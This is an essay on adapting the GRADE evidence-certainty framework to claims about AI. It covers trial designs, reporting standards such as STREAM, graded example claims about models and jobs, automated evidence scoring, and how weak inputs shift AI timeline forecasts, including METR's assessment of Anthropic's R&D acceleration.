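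Researchers can also run pragmatic trials, which test a treatment under conditions closer to routine care. The Tennessee trial of an AI tutor was pragmatic in this sense, since schools offered the tutor and students mostly ignored it. *Making trials matter*, a review of such designs, still considers randomized trials the best design for decisions about the effects of treatments, but accepts that randomization alone does not make a result apply elsewhere.

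The philosophers Jeremy Howick and Alexander Mebius think it reasonable to believe well-conducted trials when they conflict with well-conducted observational studies. This is a much more modest position than ranking every trial first. GRADE also avoids or reduces several of the standard objections to ranking kinds of study.

| Objection to hierarchies | How GRADE deals with it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
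| A poor trial outranks a good observational study | Raters lower and raise ratings, so the order can reverse | Raters may disagree about how far to move a rating |
| A sound trial may not apply elsewhere | Raters lower the rating for indirectness | The lower rating does not predict the effect in the new setting |
| Evidence about mechanisms counts for nothing | Raters can use it to judge indirectness, as with covid-19 antibodies and omicron | Such evidence has no starting rating of its own |
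| Averages hide differences between people | Raters can report groups separately when the evidence explains the difference | Unexplained differences disappear into the average |

Blunt agrees that GRADE survives most earlier philosophical criticism, but he thinks one remaining problem is serious enough to justify abandoning hierarchies altogether. He argues that high-certainty evidence about an average effect does not by itself justify a strong recommendation. If an AI tool makes half of a firm's staff 40% faster and the other half 20% slower, their speed rises by 10% on average. A larger trial would make that average more certain, but the manager still wouldn't know who should use the tool.

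That is a good reason to report how effects vary, but not to stop rating the evidence for averages. A government deciding whether to subsidize AI tutors for every school needs to know the average effect and how far to trust it. Deaton and Cartwright acknowledge that trials require few prior assumptions, which makes them useful for persuading people who distrust each other, as AI developers and their critics often do.

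### The disowned MIT paper

In November 2024 a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) released a paper on AI and the discovery of new materials. It reported that a large American company had given 1,018 scientists access to an AI tool in random order. Scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. The press covered the paper widely, and prominent economists praised it.

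In May 2025, after an internal review, MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" in the paper and asked for the paper to be removed from public sites. MIT did not disclose its detailed findings, citing student privacy laws.

A ranking based on study design would have put this paper above the study of customer-support agents described earlier, in which an employer introduced an AI assistant in stages but not at random. But the customer-support study is much better evidence, because there is no comparable reason to doubt its data. GRADE's five reasons for lowering a rating would not help much here, because they mostly concern faults in genuine research. A study with untrustworthy data should be left out, not just rated one level lower.

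The paper did not name the company, so readers could not ask it whether the experiment had taken place, whereas anyone with a computer can check the factors of RSA-896. When outsiders cannot check a study directly, giving an independent researcher access to the data, or getting confirmation from the company involved, would provide some assurance that it took place, which describing the study as "randomized" does not.

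As with the false Erdős announcement, MIT's decision removed evidence for a claim without providing any against it.

### What reporting standards add

An honest study can also be impossible to grade if the researchers leave out how they did it. Medicine has a checklist called CONSORT for reporting randomized trials. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a similar standard for the reports AI developers publish with new models. The standard covers benchmarks related to chemical and biological weapons. The team consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies to develop it.

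STREAM asks developers to explain which danger a test concerns, how they built and graded it, how they elicited the model's performance, what the results were, and how they compare with a human or other baseline. It also asks what result would have changed the developer's conclusion, whether the developer specified this in advance, and how long staff had to interpret the results before the model's release.

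A GRADE rater would need many of these details to make the required judgments. If a report gives a score of 60% but not the number of questions, a rater can't judge imprecision, because the 95% confidence interval extends about 14 points either way with 50 independent questions and about 4 with 500. If the report omits which safeguards were active, a low score could mean that the model lacked the knowledge or that it refused to answer.

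Developers also sometimes change published tests. For its o3 model, OpenAI made the multiple-choice questions in a laboratory-methods benchmark open-ended, so that they would be harder and more realistic. The change may well have improved the test, but readers can't compare the new scores with older ones unless they know exactly what changed.

McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM assesses the quality of the report, not of the test. A developer could meet every requirement by perfectly describing a poor benchmark. A checklist also can't detect invented data, since someone who makes up results can make up the methods too. When details are too dangerous to publish, the standard recommends that developers show them to an independent body and include its statement in the report. This gives readers some outside confirmation, but they must trust that body.

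Raters should treat a missing detail as unknown, not as proof that the test was bad, but it is still a reason not to give a high rating. A developer that ran a careful test can therefore gain from reporting it fully.

### Asking only whether the evidence fits

Some researchers would drop rankings and ask only whether the evidence supports the particular claim. Salaudeen and colleagues' framework works this way. In Li's more formal version, every claim has a set of requirements, and evidence justifies the claim only if it meets them all. The factors Li considers include how direct the test was, whether the evaluator was independent, whether others can reproduce the result, whether it establishes causation, and whether it applies elsewhere.

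A single ranking is hard to construct because one study may offer strong evidence of causation but weak evidence that its findings apply elsewhere, while another does the reverse. Neither is stronger overall, and which is more useful depends on the claim. Li likewise observes that a computer-checked proof may be better than any amount of informal argument for a theorem, while an independent replication may be better than many benchmark runs for a claim about biology.

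Without a ranking, people have to argue case by case about how much each study counts. A company that likes the result of its own survey can usually find a reason why a survey is the right kind of study for the claim. A ranking used as the starting point makes this harder, because anyone who departs from it has to explain why. Rankings also help readers who lack the time or expertise to assess every study from scratch.

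Matching studies to claims isn't enough to settle conflicts between studies that address the same claim. In METR's first coding trial, developers believed that AI had saved them time, while the measured times showed a slowdown. Both results concern the same people, tasks and tools, but the measured times are more trustworthy because they came from a randomized comparison, not from the developers' impressions. Kinds of evidence can therefore still be ranked for a specific claim.

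Li allows for this by comparing evidence relative to a claim or group of similar claims. Applying this approach to AI more widely would mean giving kinds of study a separate starting order for each kind of claim. A randomized trial would start above a survey for an effect claim but have no advantage over a well-documented success for an existence claim. For an inability claim, a thorough attempt to elicit the ability would start above both a trial that found no average benefit and a record of no incidents.

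## Grading a claim step by step

Once each kind of claim has its own starting order, GRADE's procedure needs few other changes to work for AI. A rater states the claim, sets a starting grade, and then lowers or raises it for stated reasons. The examples below illustrate this adapted procedure, which is not an adopted standard. The GRADE Working Group discourages "modified GRADE approaches" to avoid adding to the confusion of rival systems, and it expects raters to work from systematic reviews. The examples use GRADE's four levels but no systematic search, so they don't count as GRADE ratings.

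### The claim and its starting grade

The GRADE Working Group defines certainty as how sure one can be that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a range. A claim therefore needs a threshold before anyone can grade it. If a trial finds that AI saves programmers 20% of their time, with a 95% confidence interval from 5% to 35%, the result is precise enough for the claim that AI saves any time, but not for the claim that it saves at least 15%. The claim should also name the model, the people using it, the tasks and the comparison.

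The starting grade then depends on the kind of claim.

| Kind of claim | Starts high | Starts low | Starts very low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | A result that outsiders can check | A detailed account that outsiders cannot check | A rumor or an edited video |
| Reliability | Many attempts at a fair sample of the tasks | A few attempts at tasks the developer picked | Selected successes |
| Comparison | Fair tests of both systems on the same kind of work | Scores from unrelated tests | Users' impressions |
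| Effect | A randomized trial | An observational comparison | Users' own estimates |
| Economy or field | Representative data, for a description | The same data, for AI's effect | Reports from single firms |
| Inability | Nothing | A thorough attempt to elicit the ability | Ordinary failed attempts |

Users' estimates of their own gains start with a rating of "very low" because they resemble a case series. Guyatt and colleagues start a case series at "low" and almost always lower the rating one more level because there is no comparison group.

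No inability claim starts with a high grade, because testers can't try every prompt and tool. A developer can get a higher grade by making a narrower claim. For example, "The model failed these 200 tasks with these tools" is a reliability claim, and good records could support it with high certainty.

### Reasons for lowering the grade

When a developer tests its own model, the main concern is risk of bias. The developer picks the prompts, the tools and often the grader, and it gains from a good result. In medicine, Guyatt and colleagues suggest lowering the grade when studies at high risk of bias make up most of the weight in the pooled result, with a cutoff between 55% and 65%. Researchers seldom pool benchmark results this way. A simpler check is whether the conclusion still holds without the developer's own results.

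The likely direction of the bias matters too. In trials that added the drug primaquine to malaria treatment, doctors knew who was taking it, so they would probably have blamed it for any new symptoms. The trials still found no increase in side effects. Because the bias worked against that finding, the reviewers did not lower its grade. With AI, the direction depends on the claim, since a developer gains from a high score when selling a model and from a low one when arguing that the model is too weak to be dangerous. If a developer reports that its own model did alarmingly well on a test of dangerous skills, bias is an unlikely explanation.

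Faults in the test itself also count as risk of bias. In its latest benchmark reviews, Epoch rated one benchmark "Verified" and three "Flawed", and had too little information to judge four others (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

Indirectness covers evidence from older models, other users and artificial tasks. Guyatt and colleagues think differences between patients seldom justify lowering a grade, since a treatment usually has a similar relative effect on different people. That assumption is less safe for AI, which has sometimes helped beginners much more than experts. Medical raters are more likely to lower a grade because a study measured a surrogate outcome. For kidney patients, Guyatt and colleagues would take off two levels if a trial measured calcium and phosphate instead of fractures, but perhaps only one if it measured bone density. By the same reasoning, a multiple-choice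 score might lose two levels as evidence about paid work, and a test using real work tasks might lose one or none.

The comparison can also be indirect. In its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at about 40 minutes per task. The company's older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. This is direct evidence for a customer deciding whether to upgrade, but is of little use to one choosing between OpenAI and a rival. The problem is more serious in medicine. Of 49 American trials in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, seven began enrolling patients into a comparison group after an earlier trial had shown that group's treatment to be inferior. Drug companies were the main funders of all seven.

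Low use can also make evidence indirect, as in the Tennessee tutoring trial. In a trial with more than 84,000 people, an invitation to a colonoscopy reduced the risk of colorectal cancer by 18%. An analysis of the Norwegian participants estimated a 45% reduction for people who had the procedure. A government planning a screening program needs the first figure, while the second is closer to what a patient wants to know. Guyatt and colleagues also lower the grade when researchers describe a treatment too vaguely for others to repeat it. A result for "ChatGPT" that omits the version and settings should therefore lose a level.

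Inconsistency carries over unchanged, so raters lower the grade if tests of the same claim disagree and nobody can explain why. Imprecision also carries over, but raters have to count independent tasks or people, not total runs.

Publication bias includes companies choosing which scores to report. Reviewers who obtained the manufacturer's unpublished data on the antidepressant reboxetine found that the published trials had overstated its benefit over placebo by up to 115%. Outsiders rarely see an AI company's unpublished scores, but they can compare a launch announcement with the previous one and ask why a benchmark has disappeared. The usual statistical check in medicine looks for missing small studies with poor results. It needs about ten studies, which few AI claims have. Guyatt and colleagues recommend only two verdicts, "undetected" and "strongly suspected", because raters are guessing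 about results they can't see.

Each fault should lower the grade only once. If a company leaves out a benchmark on which its model did badly, that is publication bias. If it tries 20 different prompts on a benchmark and reports only the best score, that counts as risk of bias under GRADE.

### Reasons for raising the grade

A large effect is still a reason to raise the grade of an observational study, but a large reported effect can come from people misjudging their own work. The technical workers in METR's survey reported a median threefold speed-up, which exceeds GRADE's threshold of a doubling. The main doubt about that figure is whether they estimated it correctly, so the grade should stay at very low.

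Some effects are so obvious that nobody needs a formal comparison. Guyatt and colleagues give the example of insulin for diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes in which patients almost always did badly before insulin treatment existed. If someone who knows no Japanese uses AI to translate a Japanese contract accurately in a minute, it is equally clear that they could not have done so without it.

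A dose-response gradient is harder to apply to AI. If people gain more from more capable models, that supports the claim that AI is the cause. But more capable models are also newer, so anything else that changes over time can produce the same pattern. Randomly assigning people to older and newer models in the same month would remove this problem.

GRADE's full version can also raise a grade when the remaining confounding would bias the study against the result it found. This is useful for AI studies because the people who benefit most from AI may refuse to be in a group that can't use it. A randomized trial already starts at high, so the same reasoning can only keep its grade from being lowered.

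### Four claims graded

The table applies these steps to four claims as they stood in early December 2026. A zero means no deduction.

| Step | AI proved the Riemann hypothesis | Claude Fable 5.2 does professional work better than GPT-6.2 Astra | Current AI speeds up experienced programmers | AI is reducing the hiring of young workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of claim | Existence | Comparison | Effect | Effect on an economy |
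| Main evidence | Computer-checked proof | Epoch's work test and GDPx | METR's two coding trials | Job records from three countries |
| Starting grade | High | High | High | Low |
| Risk of bias | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Inconsistency | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Indirectness | 0 | 0 | −1 | A concern, but the grade is already at the minimum |
| Imprecision | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Publication bias | Undetected | Undetected | Undetected | Undetected |
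| Reasons to raise | None needed | None | None | None |
| Final grade | **High** | **Low** | **Low** | **Very low** |

The claim that AI proved the Riemann hypothesis with a mathematician's help gets a high grade because anyone can rerun the checks on the proof. Claude's involvement is harder to verify, but the proof's length supports it, since someone writing 1,000 lines of code a day would need about 46 years to write 17 million. The grade would fall only if all the proof checkers shared a fault or experts had missed an error in the formal statement, and both are very unlikely. A claim that Claude did most of the work would start at low because the main evidence is Levent Alpöge's own account. A full record of his exchanges with the model could raise that grade.

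The comparison of the two models loses a level because the tests disagree. Hong reported that Fable 5.2 finished 17 points ahead on Epoch's office tasks, while Kan and colleagues found GPT-6.2 Astra ahead on GDPx, 19.3% to 16.4%. The choice of tasks probably explains the disagreement, but two tests are too few to confirm this. Removing another level because neither set of tasks represents all professional work would count the same problem twice.

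Both leads are also imprecise. If each of the 206 GDPx tasks were scored pass or fail and the two models' scores were unrelated, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.8 points, larger than the 2.9-point lead. Comparing the models task by task would reduce the error, but the error would have to fall by more than half to make the lead convincing. Epoch's October round had only 11 tasks, so one task on which one model scored 100% and the other 0% would move the gap by 9 points.

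A narrower claim, that Fable 5.2 met more of Epoch's requirements on Epoch's own tasks, would lose only one level, for imprecision, and end at moderate. To raise the grade of the broad claim, testers could give both models several hundred tasks from many employers and hide from the graders which model did the work.

For the claim about programmers, the most relevant evidence is METR's second trial, in which developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. That probably made AI look less useful than it was, so it is no reason to doubt that AI saves time. The grade falls one level because the tools date from 2025, and another because both confidence intervals include zero. The first trial found a slowdown, but with even older tools, so the deduction for age already covers it. Another rater might argue that newer models almost certainly help at least as much as older ones, make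 no deduction for age, and grade the evidence as moderate.

A low grade doesn't mean the claim is probably false. Developers who refuse to work without AI presumably have some reason, and METR thinks its estimates are too low. Any claim about the size of the speed-up would get a very low grade, because the held-back tasks would then be a serious source of bias. A new trial could raise both grades if it gave programmers a fixed set of jobs, randomly decided who could use current AI tools, and found a time saving with an interval entirely above zero.

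The claim about young workers starts at low because nobody assigned AI to firms or occupations at random. It loses another level because differences in education may explain much of the American gap. Occupational exposure is also only a proxy for AI use. The effect is too small to raise the grade, since a 19% gap is a ratio of 0.81 and GRADE's threshold is 0.5. The purely descriptive claim that young Americans' employment has fallen behind in exposed occupations would start at high and drop to moderate because the payroll sample overrepresents large firms.

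A study that linked each firm's actual use of AI to its hiring records, and compared workers with the same education, could raise the causal claim's grade back to low. A large employer could provide much stronger evidence about its own hiring by introducing AI at its branches in random order, but the result might not apply to the whole economy. If hiring of young people recovered in exposed occupations while AI use kept growing, that would be evidence against the claim.

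### How far raters agree

Other raters might give these four claims different grades. Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013), in *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence*, measured how often raters disagree in medicine. After two training exercises, 25 people independently rated the evidence for 16 outcomes, first by overall impression and then with GRADE. The table shows their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

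| Raters | Overall impression, two raters | GRADE, two raters | GRADE, three raters | GRADE, four raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 research-methods students | 0.31 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 15 members of the GRADE Working Group | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

Using GRADE more than doubled the agreement between two raters, and the students did almost as well as the experts. Having pairs discuss the evidence and agree on a rating did not improve reliability further. The study's team included leading developers of GRADE, so independent results are especially useful.

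*From the Trenches* (Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues, 2012) reported much less success. Pairs of experienced reviewers applied GRADE to three systematic reviews covering 48, 66 and 75 studies. Hartling and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). If two raters agree on 70% of claims and chance agreement is 40%, kappa is 0.3 ÷ 0.6, or 0.5. For the overall grade, kappa was 0.44 in one review and 0.18 in another. It could not be calculated for the third, where the raters agreed 58% of the time.

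Raters agreed least on precision, with kappas of about 0.2 in all three reviews. They often had no agreed threshold for an important effect, and some outcomes had no pooled result to judge. Raters also disagreed about what the lowest grade meant. Some gave "low" to any claim supported by at least one study and kept "very low" for claims with no evidence.

Agreement between raters varies just as widely elsewhere. In *Systems for grading the quality of evidence and the strength of recommendations*, an early trial of the system, 17 judges rated 12 sets of evidence, and kappa ranged from 0 to 0.82. In *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice*, a more recent review of other reviews, pairs of reviewers averaged 0.75.

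*Interrater reliability of grading strength of evidence* (Berkman, Lohr and colleagues, 2013) helps explain the range. Experienced reviewers had the most difficulty when the evidence mixed trials with observational studies, measured outcomes in different ways, or seemed to show no difference. Evidence about AI often has all three features, so raters will probably agree less than they did in Mustafa and colleagues' study. They could avoid some disagreements by fixing the threshold and the meaning of each grade in advance. Publishing each rater's grade alongside the final one would show readers how much the remaining disagreements matter.

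### Automated evidence scoring

Human raters are too slow to grade every claim about AI, so one option is to use a language model. *Five lessons from building evidence-strength scoring into an AI policy tool* describes an attempt to grade policy documents this way for Policy Atlas, a search tool from the British charity Nesta that summarizes evidence on what works. The Policy Atlas team first asked a language model to give each document up to five stars according to a written rubric. The ratings were inconsistent, and users could not tell how the model had reached them.

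The team then split the job between a language model and fixed rules. The model now reads the title and abstract, assigns the document a category such as "systematic review" or "expert opinion", and gives a reason and a confidence score. The rules turn the category into a number and subtract points for small samples in studies of cause and effect. For a group of similar policies, the tool starts from the highest-scoring category of evidence and caps the score if there is only one study or the samples are small. The team compared several models and prompts on 90 human-labeled documents and chose GPT-5.2 as the most accurate.

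Users can now see why a document got its score and challenge that score. The score still reflects the kind of study, not how well the researchers did it. The MIT paper on materials discovery described itself as randomized, so a system that read only the abstract would probably have ranked it near the top. Policy Atlas also gives randomized trials and strong observational designs the same base score, to keep the scheme simple. The team doubts that one hierarchy suits every subject. In research on adult social care, for instance, a small study of people's experiences may be what a policymaker needs.

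Language models also do badly when asked to grade a claim from its wording alone. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) asked 22 open-weight models how strong the evidence was for medical claims, and their answers were no better than chance. A simple statistical classifier that used the models' internal activity did better, scoring about 72 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. But it relied mostly on word choice and did not transfer to other topics or grading systems.

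This is weak evidence about whether a model could grade studies it had read. The largest model had 70 billion parameters, well short of the frontier. About 96% of the 20,611 claims were also graded by an automated score of the quality of single trials, not by a panel of experts. The results were more encouraging when researchers had the now outdated ChatGPT-4o assess reports of trials. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* reports that it agreed with human reviewers on overall risk of bias more often than some human reviewers agree with each other, though less often than the best human pairs, who agree about 80% of the time.

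### Why a grade needs a date and a model version

A grade describes the evidence about a particular model on a particular date. In October 2026, Hong and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were tied, but a month later their successors were 17 points apart. A grade for "Claude and GPT do office work equally well" would have become misleading within weeks, even though the October test was as sound as before. The best score on GDPx also rose quickly, from 12% when the benchmark came out on November 1 to 19.3% by November 26.

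A model's score can change even if the model stays the same. Lee reported a score of 164 for Fable 5.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but Mantell and Stewart reported 166 on October 23. Epoch may have added results or recalculated the index between the two posts. Readers can reconcile the figures only if each one has a date.

How long a grade stays valid depends on the type of claim. The grade for a proof can last indefinitely. A comparison needs a new grade when either developer releases a new version. A claim about the effect of "current AI" becomes less certain as the models in the trials age. The grade for a claim that a model can't do something can expire even if the model stays the same, because someone may find a better prompt or build a better tool.

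A complete entry for the second claim in the table would read: "Claude Fable 5.2 does professional work better than GPT-6.2 Astra. Low certainty. Tests from November 2026; graded in early December 2026." If either company replaces its model, the entry remains a correct record of the old comparison. A rater applying it to the new model should lower the certainty by at least one level for indirectness, which would bring it to very low.

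## What grading changes in forecasts

Forecasters usually combine several pieces of evidence in a calculation, so a precise-looking date may rest on a staff survey or a guess. A single weak input can move the date by years. Grading identifies the weak inputs, and the calculation shows how much each one affects the date.

### How one input moves a date

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research. Its August 2026 *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when AI will fully automate coding. The forecasters define this as the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

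Their simplest model uses coding uplift, which is how many times as fast AI makes the engineers at leading AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the model tracks uplift minus one and assumes that it grows exponentially. If U is the uplift now, E is the uplift at full automation, and D is the time that uplift minus one takes to double, then:

time remaining = D × log₂((E − 1) ÷ (U − 1))

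Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a final uplift of 20. Uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If those months start in mid-August 2026, AI would fully automate coding in May 2028.

Kokotajlo chose 2 after considering sources that disagree widely. New participants in METR's second coding trial took 4% less time with AI, a speedup of 1.04 (1 ÷ 0.96), which he treated as something like a lower bound. In an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff, the average answer was 4. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had privately estimated 1.7 for AI research work as a whole.

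Changing the estimate of present uplift shifts the forecast date by D × log₂(ratio), where D is the doubling time and the ratio is between the old and new values of (uplift − 1). With a doubling time of 5 months, raising the estimate from 2 to 4 triples (uplift − 1), which makes the date 1.6 doublings, or 8 months, earlier. Lowering it from 2 to 1.04 divides (uplift − 1) by 25, which makes the date 4.6 doublings, or 23 months, later.

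| Present uplift | Source | Doublings left | Date with 5-month doublings | Date with 3.5-month doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | METR's second trial | 8.9 | April 2030 | March 2029 |
| 1.7 | Greenblatt's estimate | 4.8 | August 2028 | January 2028 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 4.2 | May 2028 | November 2027 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff survey | 2.7 | September 2027 | May 2027 |

The formula is most sensitive when uplift is close to 1, as it is in the trial results. Developers who returned for METR's second trial took 18% less time with AI, an uplift of about 1.2. Using 1.2 instead of 1.04 brings the date forward by almost a year, while raising uplift from 4 to 5 brings it forward by only two months. The trial's confidence intervals include a slowdown, which would make uplift minus one negative, and the formula would then give no date.

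The doubling time comes mainly from staff surveys. Reported uplift at Anthropic rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus one grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Kokotajlo lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because the model in the later survey, Mythos Preview, was above Anthropic's long-term trend. He settled on 5 months partly out of deference to two other researchers.

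If employees exaggerated (uplift − 1) by the same factor in both surveys, the doubling time would still be correct. But the earlier figure is a median among heavy Claude Code users, while the later one is a geometric mean, so part of the increase may come from the change in method.

There are good reasons to doubt the survey's answer of 4. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes the answer literally, to mean that Anthropic gains as much from AI as it would if its technical employees did four hours of work in every hour, including in meetings. The post calls this very unlikely. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic survey, METR (2026) found that the answers provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people have difficulty judging their own speed-up.

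Replacing the survey with Greenblatt's 1.7, which is also one person's judgment, would make the forecast date for full automation less than three months later. Changing the final uplift to the 32 from the group's full model would also have little effect, delaying that date by only 3.5 months.

### How GRADE rates the output of a model

Medicine has guidance for rating calculations like this one, because doctors and health officials often rely on models of epidemics or costs. *GRADE Guidelines 30*, by Brozek, Canelo-Aybar and colleagues, describes an approach that grew out of a 2017 workshop. Raters consider the same reasons for lowering certainty as for trials, but apply them to both the model and the evidence that goes into it.

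The most useful rule is that a forecast's inputs, taken together, can be no more certain than the weakest input to which the result is sensitive. In the coding forecast, a poor estimate of the final uplift would change the date little. Present uplift has a large effect, and both the trial and the survey are very low-certainty evidence of its size. The forecast date therefore has very low certainty too, even if uplift does grow exponentially.

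Brozek and colleagues divide indirectness into two questions. The first is whether the inputs fit the model. METR's trial mostly studied open-source developers, but the model's input should be the uplift for engineers at leading AI companies, who may have better tools. The second is whether the model's output fits the decision. A date for automated coding is only indirect evidence about when AI will automate research, because research also requires deciding what to investigate.

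To address imprecision, modelers should report how much the output varies with the inputs. The AI Futures Project publishes probability distributions and lets readers change the inputs on its website. Those distributions cannot account for every mistake in the model itself, so the forecasters adjust for this by judgment. Brendan Halstead, for instance, thought the full model's 70% chance of automated coding by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%.

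The group also estimated the date from AI company revenue and from METR's time horizons. All three methods gave similar answers, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for somewhat more confidence. Brozek and colleagues warn against counting one model as several when only its inputs differ. These three methods all set the level of ability needed for automated coding within the same larger model, so a fault in that model could affect all three results.

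The same forecasters also chose the inputs for all three methods. They tried not to look at the results first, but disclosed that Eli Lifland had seen the simple model's output before setting his uplift estimates. The agreement is still some evidence because revenue and test scores are different data, but it would be more convincing if separate teams had produced it.

Some forecast inputs are pure judgment. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain why Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April 2026. One reason was that Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, so he lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon needed for automation from three years to one year. With a constant doubling time of four months, that change alone would bring the date forward by about six months.

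### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November the forecasters gained a much-discussed new input, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR produced it. Staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They conducted about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, the computing power used to train models, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

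METR's main public measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the rates as about 15 points a year before that date and 29 after it. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

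The result depends on how METR analyzed the scores. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggests that lower figure may arise because the usual analysis understates Anthropic's earlier scores, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Every analysis found some acceleration, so the evidence that it occurred is stronger than the evidence for how large it was.

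Most of the tests have clear answers, so the scores measure progress on open-ended work only indirectly. The one-sentence summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omits this limit and states that Anthropic is developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but stressed that this was very uncertain. It thought other factors had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, but Anthropic removed the supporting evidence from the public version.

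Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers. METR could still state its main conclusions freely and say when they depended on redacted material. METR also said that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, so the unredacted report might not settle the matter.

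A serious rival explanation is that Anthropic may have gained later from the same training method that OpenAI used for its reasoning models. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced those models. Nobody credited that change to AI coding agents, which were not yet good enough. Anthropic's scores showed no such change in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025.

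Later scores could help distinguish the two explanations. If AI is speeding up research and each better model speeds it up further, growth should keep accelerating. A new training method could produce a single increase in the growth rate, followed by steady progress. nostalgebraist thinks the sparse data since late 2025 look roughly like steady progress.

Part of the apparent acceleration may be a one-time jump at the release of the Mythos models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that such a jump, with no other change in pace, could fit the public models alone, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, gets a good fit with a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, which is a smaller acceleration than METR's central estimate.

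A rater could reasonably give moderate certainty to the claim that Anthropic's scores have risen faster since October 2025. The claim that AI caused most of the acceleration starts at low certainty, because it rests on a before-and-after comparison at one company. An outside reader should lower that to very low, since nostalgebraist's explanation remains plausible and the evidence against other explanations is largely secret. METR's staff saw that evidence and may have good grounds for a higher grade. Readers have a reason to take the conclusion seriously because METR's staff are independent, but they cannot check it themselves.

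### What changed in the November forecasts

Five days after METR published its assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply shortened their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. With such a system, a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of reaching that point before 2029 at only 50%. They named METR's report as the biggest influence on the change.

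They took METR's findings to mean that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Crediting AI with 80% of the measured increase gives almost the same number, since 1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72. The table shows how this figure changes with the share credited to AI and the measured increase.

| Measured pace of progress | AI causes 50% of the increase | AI causes 80% | AI causes all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
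| 1.4 times the earlier rate | 1.20 | 1.32 | 1.40 |
| 1.9 times | 1.45 | 1.72 | 1.90 |
| 2.9 times | 1.95 | 2.52 | 2.90 |

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to turn such evidence into a date, and some depend on METR's assessment much more than others.

| Method | Main evidence | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgment | Recent pace of progress | July or September 2027 |
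| Extend the growth in uplift per index point | METR's findings, with or without self-reports | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the full model's runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | METR's findings | February 2027 (median) |
| Extend the share of research tasks that AI automates | A graph from Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in self-reported uplift | Workers' own estimates | Mid-2028 |

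A reader who put no weight on METR's findings would drop the earliest date, but the last two methods would still give late 2027 or mid-2028. Those methods rely on Anthropic's own account of its work and on workers' self-reports, which are no stronger as evidence than METR's findings. Lifland and colleagues note that self-reports may be too optimistic, but also that assuming steady exponential growth may be too cautious.

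Keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up treats that figure as known. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. Starting from 4%, the chance would rise to 29% if METR's findings were ten times as likely with such a speed-up as without it, and to 81% if they were a hundred times as likely. The grade of the evidence therefore matters most when the result is surprising. The group could reply that the surprise showed its old model was wrong, in which case the 4% deserves little weight.

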